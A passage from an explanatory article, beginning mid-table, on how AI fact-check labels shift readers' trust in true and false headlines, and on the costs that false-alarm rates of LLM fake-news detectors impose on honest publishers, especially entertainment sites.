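| True | +0.93 | +1.09 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | −0.96 | −1.02 | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Labelling a true headline false reduced people's trust in it by about one point, slightly more than labelling a false headline false did. This may be partly because people trusted the true headlines more to begin with, so their trust had further to fall. Labelling a false headline true had a smaller effect on trust.

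The label "unverifiable" usually lowered trust as well, though its effect on true headlines changed direction between the studies. Letting models answer "cannot tell" might therefore not protect genuine celebrity stories, because readers may take that answer as a hint that the story is false.

The studies had no group that rated the headlines twice without seeing a verdict, and the chatbot probably made its mistakes on the more confusing headlines. But trust in true headlines rose after one verdict and fell after the opposite one, and being asked twice is unlikely to explain both changes.

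Other experiments show benefits when the verdicts are mostly right. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* found that LLM fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, with effects similar to those of professional fact-checks. When people knew which model had written the check, reactions split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI helped people judge the stories they discussed but did not build lasting skill at judging other stories. One participant was 60% confident that a genuine report about elections in Kyrgyzstan was fake before the conversation, and fully confident that it was real afterward.

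A model's explanation can also make its error more persuasive. Si, Goyal and colleagues compared LLM explanations with search results in experiments with 80 crowdworkers (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*). The explanations helped people check claims, except when the model was convincingly wrong.

### Who pays for the mistakes

The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. If *p* is the probability that a story is fake, labelling it makes sense when

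*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed fake).

If a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed fake, *p* has to be above 75% to justify labelling a story. If 1% of stories are fake and the model has DeepSeek's error rates, a missed fake would have to be about 34 times as bad as a false alarm to justify labelling every story the model flags.

Catching more fakes might be worth any number of false alarms for some hoaxes, such as false medical advice, but evidence from Facebook and Instagram makes that harder to argue for the average user. In a field experiment during the 2020 election, researchers cut consenting users' exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for several months and found no measurable effect on numerous outcomes they had specified in advance. The result doesn't rule out serious harm to a few heavy users or from a single dangerous story.

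Readers benefit when a detector catches fakes, but much of the harm from its false alarms falls on honest publishers. The amount of harm depends partly on how a platform displays verdicts. Suppose each verdict changed trust as much as in the first study by He and colleagues, and the detector wrongly flagged 17.5% of genuine stories. If the platform displayed both "real" and "fake" labels, average trust in genuine stories would rise by 0.825 × 0.93 − 0.175 × 0.96 = 0.60 points. If it displayed only "fake" labels and trust in unlabelled stories did not change, average trust would fall by 0.17 points. These effects come from conversations about political headlines, so the numbers are only a rough guide to how labels would affect trust in celebrity news.

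Penalties for repeated flags would make the gap between genres much wider. A platform might, for example, reduce a site's reach once three of its last 20 stories have been flagged. If all 20 are genuine, and errors are independent, DeepSeek's false-positive rates give an entertainment site a 71% chance of being penalized and a hard-news site an 18% chance. That is a gap of 53 percentage points, compared with ten for a single story. The platform could avoid most of these penalties by counting only flags that a human fact-checker has confirmed.
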